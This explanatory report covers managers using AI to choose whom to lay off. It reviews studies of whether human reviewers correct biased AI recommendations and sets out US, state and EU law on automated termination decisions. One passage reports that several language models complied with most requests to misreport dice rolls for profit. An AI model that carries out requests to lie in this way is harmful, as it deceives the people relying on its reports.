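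Most managers who use AI still make some of the decision themselves, so their biases can mix with the AI's. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings. Their wish to protect relationships at work brought back the bias that the algorithm was meant to remove. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people can also take on an AI's bias.

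## Does human review correct the AI?

Human review corrects some of an AI's errors, but not reliably. In experiments, people tend to copy a biased AI's choices, and managers score poorly when they check documents for errors. But recruiters in Denmark partly corrected an AI that favoured men. None of these studies involved layoffs, so they are only indirect evidence about managers who review a layoff list.

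The survey's most repeated figure is that 43% have let AI decide alone. If human review rarely changes the AI's decisions, these managers may have laid off much the same people as they would have after checking the list.

### Copying a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how a biased AI affects the people who use it. They gave 528 online participants five résumés for a job and four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

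Participants chose without AI for one job, then with simulated AI recommendations for three more. Some recommendations favoured neither group. Others had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on how often real language models preferred White candidates, or a severe one, which recommended only one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant picked mostly White candidates |
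|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% |
| Severely favoured non-White candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so at almost exactly the same rate. They resisted a little only when the bias was severe.

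The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to. But managers planning layoffs often have to choose between equally good employees, and they might well let the AI decide.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing may have reduced the effect. The test is a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Participants who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such a test would help.

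Distrusting the AI only sometimes helped participants resist its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They may have resisted only the bias they recognised. A manager would probably find it even harder to recognise a bias against people on leave hidden in a productivity score.

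In the July survey, 91% of managers said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. This experiment suggests that the recommendation can change what people agree with, so managers may mean what they said and still approve a biased list.

### Why reviewers go along with it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. A good AI can make this worse, because most checks find nothing wrong and reviewers stop looking. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, while those with a better one seemed to fall "asleep at the wheel".

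Time pressure is another cause. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. Dana, the invented manager from earlier, spent five minutes on her list.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need to spot an error. In the earlier example of three engineers, a reviewer who sees only the task totals can't tell that the lowest total is due to parental leave.

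Disagreeing with the AI also takes more effort than agreeing. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports interviews with 16 workers whose employers had introduced AI. One worker said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". In a layoff, a manager who takes a name off the list may have to put someone else on it.

Finally, when several people share responsibility, each may leave the checking to someone else. Dana may assume that HR will check her three names, while HR assumes she already has. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check less carefully when they see the AI as a colleague. They gave 813 HR and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Every manager in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers attributed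 them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

Managers who thought an AI tool had written the documents scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Their score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, and they assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for another review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

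Only 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies, so this result comes from a small part of the sample. Several of the researchers work at the consulting firm BCG. Its summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), says managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that limit. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also describes the effect as applying to managers in general.

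*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite effect, that people feel more responsible for a bad outcome when they worked with an AI than with a colleague. Both can be true, because people can blame themselves afterwards for an error they didn't look for at the time.

### Reviewers who disagree with the AI

Professionals don't always defer to AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants at a time. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose did in a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and some had an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with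 an AI which kind they had.

The professionals followed both AIs equally, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The European Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) says people were just as likely to follow either AI, which could give the impression that they deferred to both.

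The biased AI still influenced the professionals, who somewhat favoured women without AI but favoured men when they used it. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicants affected their choices as much with AI as without it. A reviewer can therefore adopt some of the AI's bias and add their own.

Kaya and Bogers provide the best evidence that review can help. In 2023 Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, began showing its recruiters 100 AI-recommended candidates for each vacancy. They could use or ignore the list, and could also search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Across 58,765 vacancies, the researchers calculated the ratio of women's chances of selection to men's, where 1 means equal chances.

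For the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, so their review closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Adding the candidates recruiters found themselves raised it to 0.85. When recruiters ignored the AI, the ratio was 0.81.

The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may reflect the kinds of vacancies they used it for. Equal chances also don't prove that they contacted the best candidates. Still, the recruiters were doing their normal work, so the result is more relevant to employers than one from a four-minute online task.

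*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination can still beat the AI alone if the person is the better judge, so this finding doesn't mean that a human reviewer makes the AI's decisions worse.

### When the manager wants a bad list

A reviewer won't correct an error they welcome. A manager who wants to get rid of someone on medical leave may be glad when the AI picks that person to be laid off, and may even have worded the request to get that result.

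*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote exact rules for a machine to follow, and about 50% when they chose example data to train it. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15% were honest.

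People seem more willing to cheat if they don't have to say so explicitly. Similarly, a manager who would never tell an AI to pick people on medical leave might ask it for the "least committed" employees.

The experiment applies less well to chatbots. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as among those who wrote exact rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human helpers.

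The bigger difference was that many human helpers refused requests to cheat fully, even though obeying paid more, while four language models complied with 79% to 98% of them. Explicitly forbidding false reports reduced the models' compliance. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer models may refuse more often.

Managers also have more at stake than a few cents, including the risk of a lawsuit, so the percentages don't predict how many would misuse AI in a layoff. But a manager who asks a chatbot for names avoids the objection an HR assistant might raise to an improper request.

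### How many errors review removes

Suppose an AI lists 100 people for a layoff, and 20 of them don't belong there under the company's criteria. Reviewers catch a quarter of those errors, or 5, but they also wrongly reverse 5% of the 80 correct choices, or 4. That leaves 15 of the original errors and adds 4 new ones, so review reduces the total from 20 to 19.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewers correct more errors than they add. If the AI made only 10 errors, the same reviewers would correct 2.5 on average and add 4.5, raising the total to 12. The table compares them with more careful reviewers, who correct 75% of the errors and reverse only 2% of the sound choices.

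| AI errors per 100 names | Reviewers | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Catch 25%, reverse 5% | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| 10 | Catch 25%, reverse 5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 20 | Catch 75%, reverse 2% | 15 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Catch 75%, reverse 2% | 7.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

These numbers are invented, and adding up the errors assumes that each does equal harm. In the first row, the four people wrongly taken off the list keep their jobs, and the harm falls on whoever replaces them on the list. If the company still wants 100 layoffs, it needs nine more names. In that case, 15 people lose their jobs by mistake if all nine belong on the list, and 24 do if none belong, which is more than if nobody had reviewed the list.

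So reviewers also need to see the people the AI didn't list. Otherwise they can remove names but have no good way to choose replacements.

### Can a review requirement protect a bad tool?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed tool by reassuring the public without fixing it. Green would make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that their form of oversight works.

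His argument about governments also fits companies. An employer can defend a poor scoring system by saying that a manager approved every name, even if no manager ever changed one. If the list turns out to be unfair, the employer can blame the manager.

*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. A worker may want a person to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the AI, but a reviewer who only forwards the AI's list does neither.

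There is also evidence that reviewers can sometimes correct an AI. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and the Danish recruiters reduced their AI's bias. Although participants in their study mostly copied the AI, Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from such decisions.

Green convincingly warns against using human review to excuse a bad tool, but this does not justify letting AI decide alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's law explicitly mentions the underlying problem, automation bias.

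### What effective review needs

Five conditions would probably make review of a layoff list more effective, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What it could mean in a layoff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view first | Dana writes down three names before she asks the chatbot | Little direct evidence in these studies |
| Access to the underlying records | She sees reviews, output and absences as well as a score | Some, mainly from Denmark |
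| Time | She can read each person's file | Mostly indirect |
| Authority to disagree | She can change a name without a fight | Interviews support it, but it can let in her own bias |
| Records of reversals | HR logs each change and the reason for it | Researchers recommend it but haven't tested its effect here |

If Dana writes down her own names before seeing the AI's, she can at least see whether the AI changed her mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in an experiment because it shows the AI's influence on the final choice, but that doesn't establish that the order leads to better choices. The Danish recruiters looked at the AI's list first, and the candidates they then found themselves had the highest ratio in the study, at 0.88.

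There is better evidence that access to records helps. Among the AI's recommendations, the Danish ratio was 0.65 for candidates recruiters only saw, 0.74 for those whose details they opened, and 0.79 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny is the likely reason.

In a layoff, though, full records would also let a manager hold someone's leave against them.

More time should help reviewers, but Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit, as did Wiles and colleagues, so their results can't show how much. Kaya and Bogers suggest that heavy workloads may explain some of the monthly changes in the Danish ratio. Even at four minutes each, checking 100 names takes nearly seven hours.

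Reviewers with the authority to overrule the AI also need to know when to do so. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues could overrule it freely, and did so partly to suit their own preferences. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule it. In interviews, they also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so reviewers like them may not challenge unfair layoff criteria.

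Records of reversals would show whether reviewers ever change the AI's layoff list, but not whether they are right to change it. If they change nothing, the list may have no mistakes, or nobody may have read it. Later performance can't show whether the decisions were right either, because the company never sees how the people it laid off would have done.

Before a real layoff, a company could test whether its reviewers correct the AI's mistakes, much as Wiles and colleagues tested managers. It could give reviewers a practice list with some deliberately wrong names, then count how many errors they catch and how many sound choices they reverse.

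## Does the law allow AI to make the final decision?

In most of the United States, the law allows AI to make the final decision on layoffs. No general federal law requires a person to choose whom to lay off, or to check a list that AI has drawn up. But an employer is liable for a discriminatory choice whether a manager or a program made it. From July 2027, California will ban employers from relying solely on AI to terminate someone, although the new law doesn't mention layoffs. EU law already restricts fully automated decisions of this kind.

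### What federal law forbids

Most American jobs are "at will", which means the employer can end them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, even a bad one. A company could choose whom to lay off at random or let a chatbot choose. Union contracts and civil-service rules can limit this freedom, but for most private companies the main limits are the laws against discrimination and retaliation.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it means for a layoff |
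|---|---|---|
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 or over | Age can't be the reason for choosing someone |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Qualified workers with a disability | Disability can't be the reason, and the employer must make reasonable accommodations |
| Family and Medical Leave Act | Eligible workers who take leave for a serious illness, a new child or a sick relative | Taking the leave can't count against them |
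| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | All workers, against bias by race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy) or national origin | None of these can be a reason |
| Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | Workers with limitations from pregnancy or childbirth | The employer must make reasonable accommodations and can't punish someone for asking |

Of the five laws, the leave law has the highest size threshold, at 50 employees, so all five apply to the companies in the July survey.

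None of these laws has an exception for software. An employer that lets AI choose whom to lay off has still decided to use the tool and acted on its answer, so blaming the AI is no more of a defence than blaming a supervisor.

Letting AI make the final decision may make a layoff harder to defend, because the employer usually has to give a reason. In a typical case without direct evidence of bias, the worker presents facts that raise a suspicion of it, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the worker tries to show that the reason is false. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the employer's reason must be "clear and reasonably specific". "The chatbot ranked her last" hardly meets that standard, and the company may have no better reason to give if nobody examined why the AI ranked her there.

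Bias can also come from the records an AI uses. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a supervisor's biased reports lead another official to fire someone. That official was human, but the reasoning seems to apply to a program that ranks staff using a biased manager's reviews.

### When a manager has AI weigh age

In the survey, 14% of the managers who use AI for layoffs have it consider age. Whether this is illegal depends on how the AI uses the information. A manager who tells a chatbot to favour younger staff is discriminating intentionally, and the prompt is written evidence of it. Supplying ages only to check whether a draft list affects some age groups more than others is not intentional discrimination, and lawyers recommend it.

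Under *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a worker who sues for intentional age discrimination must show that the decision would have been different if age had played no part. Showing that age was one of several factors isn't enough. Suppose a program scores staff out of 100, takes 5 points off anyone over 50, and selects everyone below 60 for layoff. A 55-year-old with a final score of 58 would have had 63 without the deduction and kept her job. A colleague of the same age with a final score of 40 would have been laid off anyway. An expert can check this by rerunning a fixed formula without the deduction, but a chatbot's answer may change from one run to the next even if the age stays the same.

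Of these managers, 32% have AI weigh tenure and 42% have it weigh salary. Both often rise with age, but the Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) that a decision based on years of service isn't automatically a decision based on age. A company can therefore use either factor without intending to discriminate by age, though it may still face legal trouble over the effect on older workers.

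### When a manager has AI weigh medical leave

The 31% who have AI consider sick days or medical leave may be taking a bigger risk. Federal regulations forbid employers from using leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act as "a negative factor" in employment decisions. A manager who tells AI to mark people down for long absences breaks that rule if the absences include protected leave. The law usually doesn't protect a day off with a cold, but state or local sick-leave laws may.

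An employer can lay off a person on protected leave if it can show that the person would have lost the job anyway, for example because it closed the whole department.

The law is less clear when the AI has no record of the leave. Ben, the invented engineer from earlier, ranked last because he had spent 13 weeks on parental leave and the program counted total tasks. Federal law protects up to 12 weeks of leave a year, so it could cover nearly all of that absence. In *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), a federal appeals court said that an employer doesn't have to lower its standards for the time someone is at work, but may have to adjust them to avoid penalising protected absence. A ranking by tasks per week worked would fit that ruling, while a ranking by total tasks probably wouldn't. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so arbitrators in the Meta cases don't have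 to follow it.

Disability law can require an employer to change how it measures someone's work. If arthritis slows an employee's typing, a reasonable accommodation might be to judge that person on finished work instead of keystrokes. Someone has to know about the condition and make the change, and a company that lets software rank employees without human review may have no point at which anyone could do this.

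Managers could also be sued personally. The leave law's definition of an employer includes people who act in the company's interest, so courts have allowed workers at private companies to sue individual supervisors. Federal laws against age, disability, race and sex discrimination generally make only the employer liable.

### Disparate impact

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, workers can challenge a criterion that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. These claims matter a great deal for AI because often nobody intended the result or knew which details the model used.

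Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are 40 or older. Without entering anyone's age, it has AI rank all 1,000 by how often they use new software, then lays off the 90 who use it least.

| Age group | Employees | Laid off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or older | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Under 40 | 600 | 30 | 5% |

The older employees lose their jobs at three times the rate of the younger ones. If age were unrelated to the ranking, about 36 of the 90 people laid off would be 40 or older. The actual number is about 5.4 standard deviations higher, and courts commonly treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as unlikely to be due to chance.

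Under the age law, the employer can still win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A software company might prove this if the people it keeps will need the new tools every day. The test is stricter for race and sex, where the employer must show that the criterion is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, workers can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful criterion that would affect their group less.

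In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the age law requires the employer to prove that its layoff criteria were reasonable. Managers at the laboratory had scored staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, then added points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40. An employer would have to prove the same thing if AI had produced the scores, and could hardly do so without knowing which factors the AI had used.

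An employer that finds a gap before the layoff can't always correct it by changing the scores. Title VII forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. If a court regarded an AI score as a test, adding points to women's scores to balance the list would be illegal. The company would have to change or drop the criterion causing the gap. Adjusting output for weeks of leave is different, because it applies to everyone who took leave.

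In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC, which handles workers' discrimination complaints, then decided to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The order didn't repeal the law, so workers can still sue and states can still enforce their own statutes. But without help from the EEOC, which can demand a company's records, a single worker rarely has enough data to calculate the rates in the table.

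The data may become scarcer. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) describes an EEOC plan to stop requiring large employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces, a requirement that has been in place for more than 60 years. Raoul and 21 other attorneys general objected that the change would probably increase discrimination. A bill to write disparate impact into the Illinois Human Rights Act was waiting for the governor's signature in July, according to Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*.

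### What older workers must be told

Under federal law, older workers sometimes get the figures they need. In a group layoff, a worker aged 40 or over can validly give up age-discrimination claims in return for severance pay only if the employer allows 45 days to consider the offer and 7 days to change their mind. The employer must also describe the group it chose from, state any eligibility factors and time limits, and list the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept.

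In the example above, each older employee could use this list to find the 15% and 5% rates. If the disclosure is defective, the employee can sue for age discrimination and keep the severance pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998).

These rules don't explicitly require the employer to disclose that it used AI. Courts have disagreed about whether "eligibility factors" include the criteria for choosing whom to lay off. If they do, the employer would have to describe what the AI considered, which could be difficult if its managers asked a chatbot. The rules also don't apply if the employer never asks for a waiver. The list doesn't show employees' race, sex or use of leave.

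### Can workers sue the software company?

The law might allow AI to make the final decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, which sells HR systems, discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software was biased.

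The case concerns hiring, but the same theory could apply to a vendor whose product recommends whom to lay off. The theory would be harder to apply to the maker of a general chatbot that a manager consulted without telling anyone, because the employer never gave that company a role in its decisions. Either way, the employer would still be liable.

### State law in December 2026

States have gone further than Congress, but only California's new law will require human review before a termination takes effect.

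| Rule | Start date | Does it cover layoffs? | Does it require human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules | 1 October 2025 | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 | Yes, as terminations | No, but decisions without it trigger other duties |
| California SB 7 | None, vetoed in October 2025 | Probably would have | Would have |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Probably | Yes, if the employer relies mainly on AI |
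| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Yes, as discharges | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Probably | Only afterwards, on request and if commercially reasonable |

The National Law Review article *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also lists Connecticut, Texas and New York City among the places that restrict automated employment decisions. New York City's law covers hiring and promotion but not layoffs.

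### California's existing rules

The California Civil Rights Council's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated decisions since 1 October 2025. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the rules impose anti-discrimination duties on employers that use automated decision tools. Employers must also keep the related data for four years, which could help a worker who sues long after a layoff. The rules treat evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim. In the July survey, 58% of managers couldn't say that their company had tested its AI.

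California's privacy rules deal more directly with decisions that no human reviews. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (2025) confirms that they cover termination. Employers must assess the risks, notify people before using the technology, and give them rights to opt out and to see information about the decision. They have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

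An employer can avoid these duties by keeping a person meaningfully involved. That person must know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Dana, the invented manager who spent five minutes reading the three names a chatbot gave her, had the authority but looked at nothing else, so her company would have trouble arguing that she was meaningfully involved.

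For a termination, the employer can also refuse an opt-out if it lets the worker appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. So the privacy rules discourage unreviewed layoffs without banning them. They protect only California residents and mostly apply to for-profit businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large amounts of personal data.

### The "No Robo Bosses" laws

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October.

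Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), sets different duties depending on how heavily an employer relies on the tool:

- An employer must not rely *solely* on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- If it relies *primarily* on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If that fails, the employer can't use the output.
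- If it relies on the system less than that, it doesn't have to corroborate the decision or notify the worker.

The employer must give workers in the second group a written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person checked the result. The workers can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

A court would probably apply SB 947 to layoffs, though employers can't be sure until one has. The law doesn't define "termination" or mention layoffs, but in ordinary usage, a company that permanently lays someone off has terminated that person's employment. An employer could argue that "disciplinary or termination decision" means action against an individual, and that California names layoffs when it wants to regulate them. The state's existing layoff-notice law does name them, and lists "termination" separately, according to the California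 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 951*. But "termination" in that law means closing a workplace, so the comparison doesn't help the employer much.

The definition of an automated system is broad enough to include a chatbot that recommends names. If Dana worked in California after July 2027, forwarding the chatbot's list after a quick read would probably break the law. She would have to compare the three names with the reviews and other records, and the company would have to send three notices. If she had chosen the names herself and used the chatbot only to tidy up her memo, neither duty would apply.

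"Primarily" will cause disputes, because the law doesn't define it and employers have a reason to say that their managers relied mostly on their own judgement. National Law Review expects litigation over the word. To limit this problem, the law makes the employer prove its case once someone shows that it used an automated system. However, in the text CalMatters published, that clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits terminations. "Deactivation" usually means removing a gig worker from an app, and the word looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. An employer facing a claim over a layoff could try to use the omission to avoid the burden of proof.

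Corroboration also won't catch every unfair choice. A reviewer could confirm that Ben completed 130 tasks and approve his layoff without noticing that he was on leave for half the period. Ben might still have a claim, because a separate clause forbids using a system to break employment law.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of 100 unreviewed layoffs counted as one violation, the total would be $50,000, which is little for a large company. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and court orders. The law gives workers no direct right to sue, but National Law Review notes that they may try to use another California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code.

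California also enacted a requirement that employers disclose some AI-driven layoffs, relocations and terminations, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026). The requirement covers AI as a reason for job cuts, not the use of AI to choose who loses their job.

### Illinois and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that discriminates in employment decisions, even unintentionally. National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026) reports that the law lists discharge among the decisions it covers and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. The law doesn't require anyone to review the AI's result.

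The state has not yet settled the requirements for that notice. Draft rules published in May would have required it whenever AI was used to "influence or facilitate" a decision, whether or not the AI discriminated. Their examples included productivity scores used in disciplinary action, according to National Law Review's *Illinois’ Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The state withdrew the draft on 2 June to consult other agencies, but the law still applies.

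Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer that uses AI to "materially influence" an important decision must give notice beforehand. If the outcome is bad for the worker, the employer must explain the AI's role within 30 days. The worker can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review.

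The law probably covers layoffs. It protects employees as well as applicants, and its definition of an adverse outcome includes a decision that "terminates" access to an opportunity. But it describes covered employment as an opportunity that "creates or may create" an employment relationship, so an employer could argue that it applies only to hiring.

Under Colorado's definition of human review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, look at the primary evidence and not default to the AI's answer. But the review comes after the decision, when the employer may already have reassigned the person's work, and the employer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 19 November require companies that refuse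 a review to support the refusal with specific evidence.

Colorado's law can still apply when a manager makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that AI output can count as an influence if the person making the decision merely reviews it. A tool that only summarises or organises information is exempt, as is an ordinary spreadsheet. Dana could have a chatbot summarise twelve reviews without triggering the law, but having it name the three weakest people would trigger it. A spreadsheet that ranked Ben last because of his leave would be exempt, even though the result for him would be the same as if AI had ranked him.

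The AI company xAI has sued to block the law. It has until about 17 December, 28 days after the adoption of the rules, to ask the court to stop them. Colorado's attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Workers can't sue under the law, so an employer that ignores it faces little immediate risk.

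### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions* describes three ways of opposing such laws: proposed federal legislation, Justice Department lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the state law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. When Newsom signed SB 947, National Law Review still described the states as acting "amid federal inaction". Employers in California and Colorado therefore have to prepare for rules that Congress or the courts might later block.

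### Europe

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as losing a job clearly does. An unreviewed layoff, of the kind that 43% of the surveyed managers reported, would generally be illegal in the EU.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Employers would struggle to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, since a person could usually read the files instead. Consent is also doubtful at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the worker can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

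Human review that is only a formality doesn't satisfy Article 22. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the drivers' cases. The court found too little evidence of what the staff knew or did, and described their involvement as not much more than "a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, so judges can disagree about how much review is enough.

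In a related case, the same court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to tell drivers more about its automated systems, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Workers often need such information before they can show that nobody reviewed a decision.

A score can also count as the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The same reasoning might apply to a layoff score that managers always follow, even if a manager signs the layoff list.

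The EU's AI Act classes AI meant for decisions about promotion or termination as high-risk, but doesn't ban employers from using it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. An employer that uses a general chatbot to choose people for layoffs may also take on the heavier duties of a provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its developer didn't intend.

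The EU's Platform Work Directive sets the clearest rule. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, and the worker has a right to an explanation and a review. The directive covers drivers and couriers who find work through apps, including self-employed ones, but not ordinary office staff. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar protection for all workers.

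### What employers and unions argue

Employers mainly object that these rules cover too much, and Newsom made the same point when he vetoed SB 7. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that he criticised its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied even to basic scheduling software. Workers who receive a notice about every routine program may well ignore the important ones.

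SB 947 addresses much of that objection by requiring a notice only when an employer relied primarily on an automated system. Its sponsors also dropped provisions that would have let workers sue for damages and obtain the last 12 months of their data, according to drafts collected by CalMatters. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes a version that also covered deactivations. The final law dropped protection for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), so the Flex drivers who say Amazon's software removed them would gain nothing from it.

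Discrimination law already applies to AI, as businesses also argue, but it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot confuses two employees with the same surname and picks the wrong one, the company may not have broken any federal law, because it can lay off an at-will employee by mistake. A duty to check the files gives that person some protection.
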